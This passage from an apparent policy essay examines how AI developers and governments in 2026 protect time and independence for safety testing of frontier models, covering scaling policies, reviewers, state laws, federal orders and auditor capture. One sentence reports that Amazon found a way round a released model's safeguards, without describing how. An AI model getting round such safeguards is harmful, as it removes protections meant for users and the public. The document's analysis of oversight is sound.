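Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to stop training if a model became too capable for the company to be confident of its safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

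Anthropic's policy still contains two firm promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace the company's own researchers. One applies when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, and the other when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither applies in a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to cut an examination short is likely to be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

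Whether this change is reasonable depends on what a lone pause would achieve. If competitors would carry on, Anthropic would have lost its position by keeping the old promise, with little gain in safety. But a promise can influence competitors, regulators and a company's own staff before anyone has to keep it, and it loses most of that influence once people expect the company to drop it under pressure. Thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless.

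One part of the new policy makes it harder for Anthropic to justify going ahead by pointing to competitors. If its case rests heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks, the executives, the board and the trust must all approve it.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that a gate can slow development. Its framework requires safeguards during development, not just at release, once a model reaches the "Critical" level. In September the company announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached that level for the first time. The possibility had already led to the August pause in training described earlier. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). These steps also followed the Hugging Face attack, so the threshold may not have been the only cause.

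A gate also needs people to operate it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### When a testing rule uses up the time for testing

The first version of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment every three months. According to its record of policy changes, Anthropic found that this forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, with an earlier assessment required if the models' effective computing power had quadrupled.

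Anthropic now publishes its risk reports every three to six months rather than with each release. A launch date therefore can't cut short the work on a report, but the company releases most models without waiting for the next one. In July 2026 Anthropic also allowed each report to describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so that staff would not have to deal with last-minute changes. A team that examines models could copy this rule by fixing the version it examines for a set period, though it would then have to check what had changed since.

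This is only Anthropic's account of its own rules, and the company had an interest in a lighter schedule. Still, it fits the Ontario result. People who must produce something regularly can comply by producing it less carefully.

### Reviewers with the power to stop a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, which leadership may reject. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power, because the job includes approving development and deployment decisions. But the officer is an employee, and people find it harder to use a veto when they could lose their job over it.

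Every rule described so far lets somebody senior make the final decision. That can be reasonable, since a rule without exceptions could block an urgent security fix. It matters more whether others can see a record of each override. Anthropic sends the board and the trust the decision, the risk report and the staff's criticisms of it. It also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out too much.

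Anthropic's rules for external reviewers are stricter than those for staff. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with people there, and their organisation's income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers receive a report with almost nothing removed and have 30 days to comment, which is much better than the few days some evaluators described to Axios. They may also criticise the company publicly.

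The full process is compulsory only if the trust asks for a review, or if a report covers a highly capable model and the report's public version omits something important. Reviewers may receive the report after the executives have made their decision, but Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider it.

Testing during training could protect more time than a longer wait at the end. Suppose an examination takes 20 days, and examiners can do 12 days of it on snapshots of the model while training continues. Only 8 days of examination then remain after training. The saving shrinks if the finished model differs from the snapshots, since examiners have to repeat some of their work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing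 any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, and its guidelines are a first draft.

Outsiders can't test a model during training without access to it. Lawrence Chan argues that evaluators have poor working conditions because they rely on companies' goodwill. If he is right, giving evaluators a right to test would help more than fixing any one of those conditions.

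Rules can also protect staff who object. Anthropic's employees can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to investigate, to protect whoever reports from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public. These protections would have been more useful to the OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring than to the testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off, because the testers had only a vague doubt about the model and no breach of policy to report.

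### Public rules in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (quoted by METR). A company that publishes a promise about testing must therefore keep it or openly change it. The law also requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, and protects staff responsible for assessing serious risks if they report a danger. It sets no minimum period for testing, and because companies write their own frameworks, the law may encourage them to promise less. New York's RAISE Act, which takes a similar approach, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

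Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice to help show that they comply with its AI Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, so they must decide in advance what counts as too dangerous. Under the code, they should also give evaluators adequate time and, with some exceptions, use independent outside evaluators. The code probably comes closest to protecting both the time for testing and its independence, although "adequate" is open to wide interpretation.

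The US federal government has relied on requests and voluntary agreements. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* describes a June 2026 executive order that created a scheme in which developers can give officials up to 30 days to examine their strongest models before launch. CGTN (2026) reports that an early draft allowed up to 90 days and that companies had wanted 14. Because 30 days is the maximum, a company can take part and still allow much less time.

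Later that month, the government intervened more forcefully in two releases, both described in Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government barred non-US citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a way round its safeguards. Anthropic could not tell who was a citizen, so it suspended the model for everyone and restored it on 1 July with better detection. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The extra time led to some work on Fable 5, but it came after the public release, and neither company could have planned for it. Both asked for a more standard process.

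The White House reviewed an evaluation framework with leading companies in August but declined to publish it, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about this. A developer can't easily set aside time for tests it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't judge whether the tests are thorough.

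The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, calls for four layers of checking: internal controls, an internal team that tests the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

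| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. They could also start work a month before the minimum standards exist. If they help write the standards, they will later be auditing their own advice. These dates don't require a release to wait for an audit, so the accord gives examiners more colleagues without necessarily giving them more time.

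### Paperwork, delay and captured auditors

A fair criticism of many of these rules is that they produce documents instead of knowledge. Anthropic's roughly annual outside review of its policy, for example, covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. Deng and colleagues want regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance, which is harder to enforce because an inspector can easily confirm that a report exists but needs time and expertise to judge it. Requiring a few pieces of evidence that reviewers can check, such as the most worrying transcripts, seems a better compromise than a longer form.

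Delay has drawbacks too. Users wait for a useful product, and a careful company may lose customers to a less careful one. Safeguards also take resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. A rule that applies to all competitors removes much of the commercial disadvantage of waiting, which is the best argument for making it law. Even so, in a September poll cited by The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 55% of respondents thought it would be good to slow AI development.

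The third objection is that auditors may come to serve the companies that pay them. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In an experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories responded by polluting less.

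The experiment changed several things together, so we can't tell which mattered most. Randomly assigning auditors to AI developers would be difficult, because few organisations can audit a frontier model and some of those have ties to particular companies. A central fund would be easier to arrange. A model is harder to recheck than a chimney, but a regulator could occasionally give auditors a model with a planted flaw and see whether they report it. The accord's signatories will each hire their own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.
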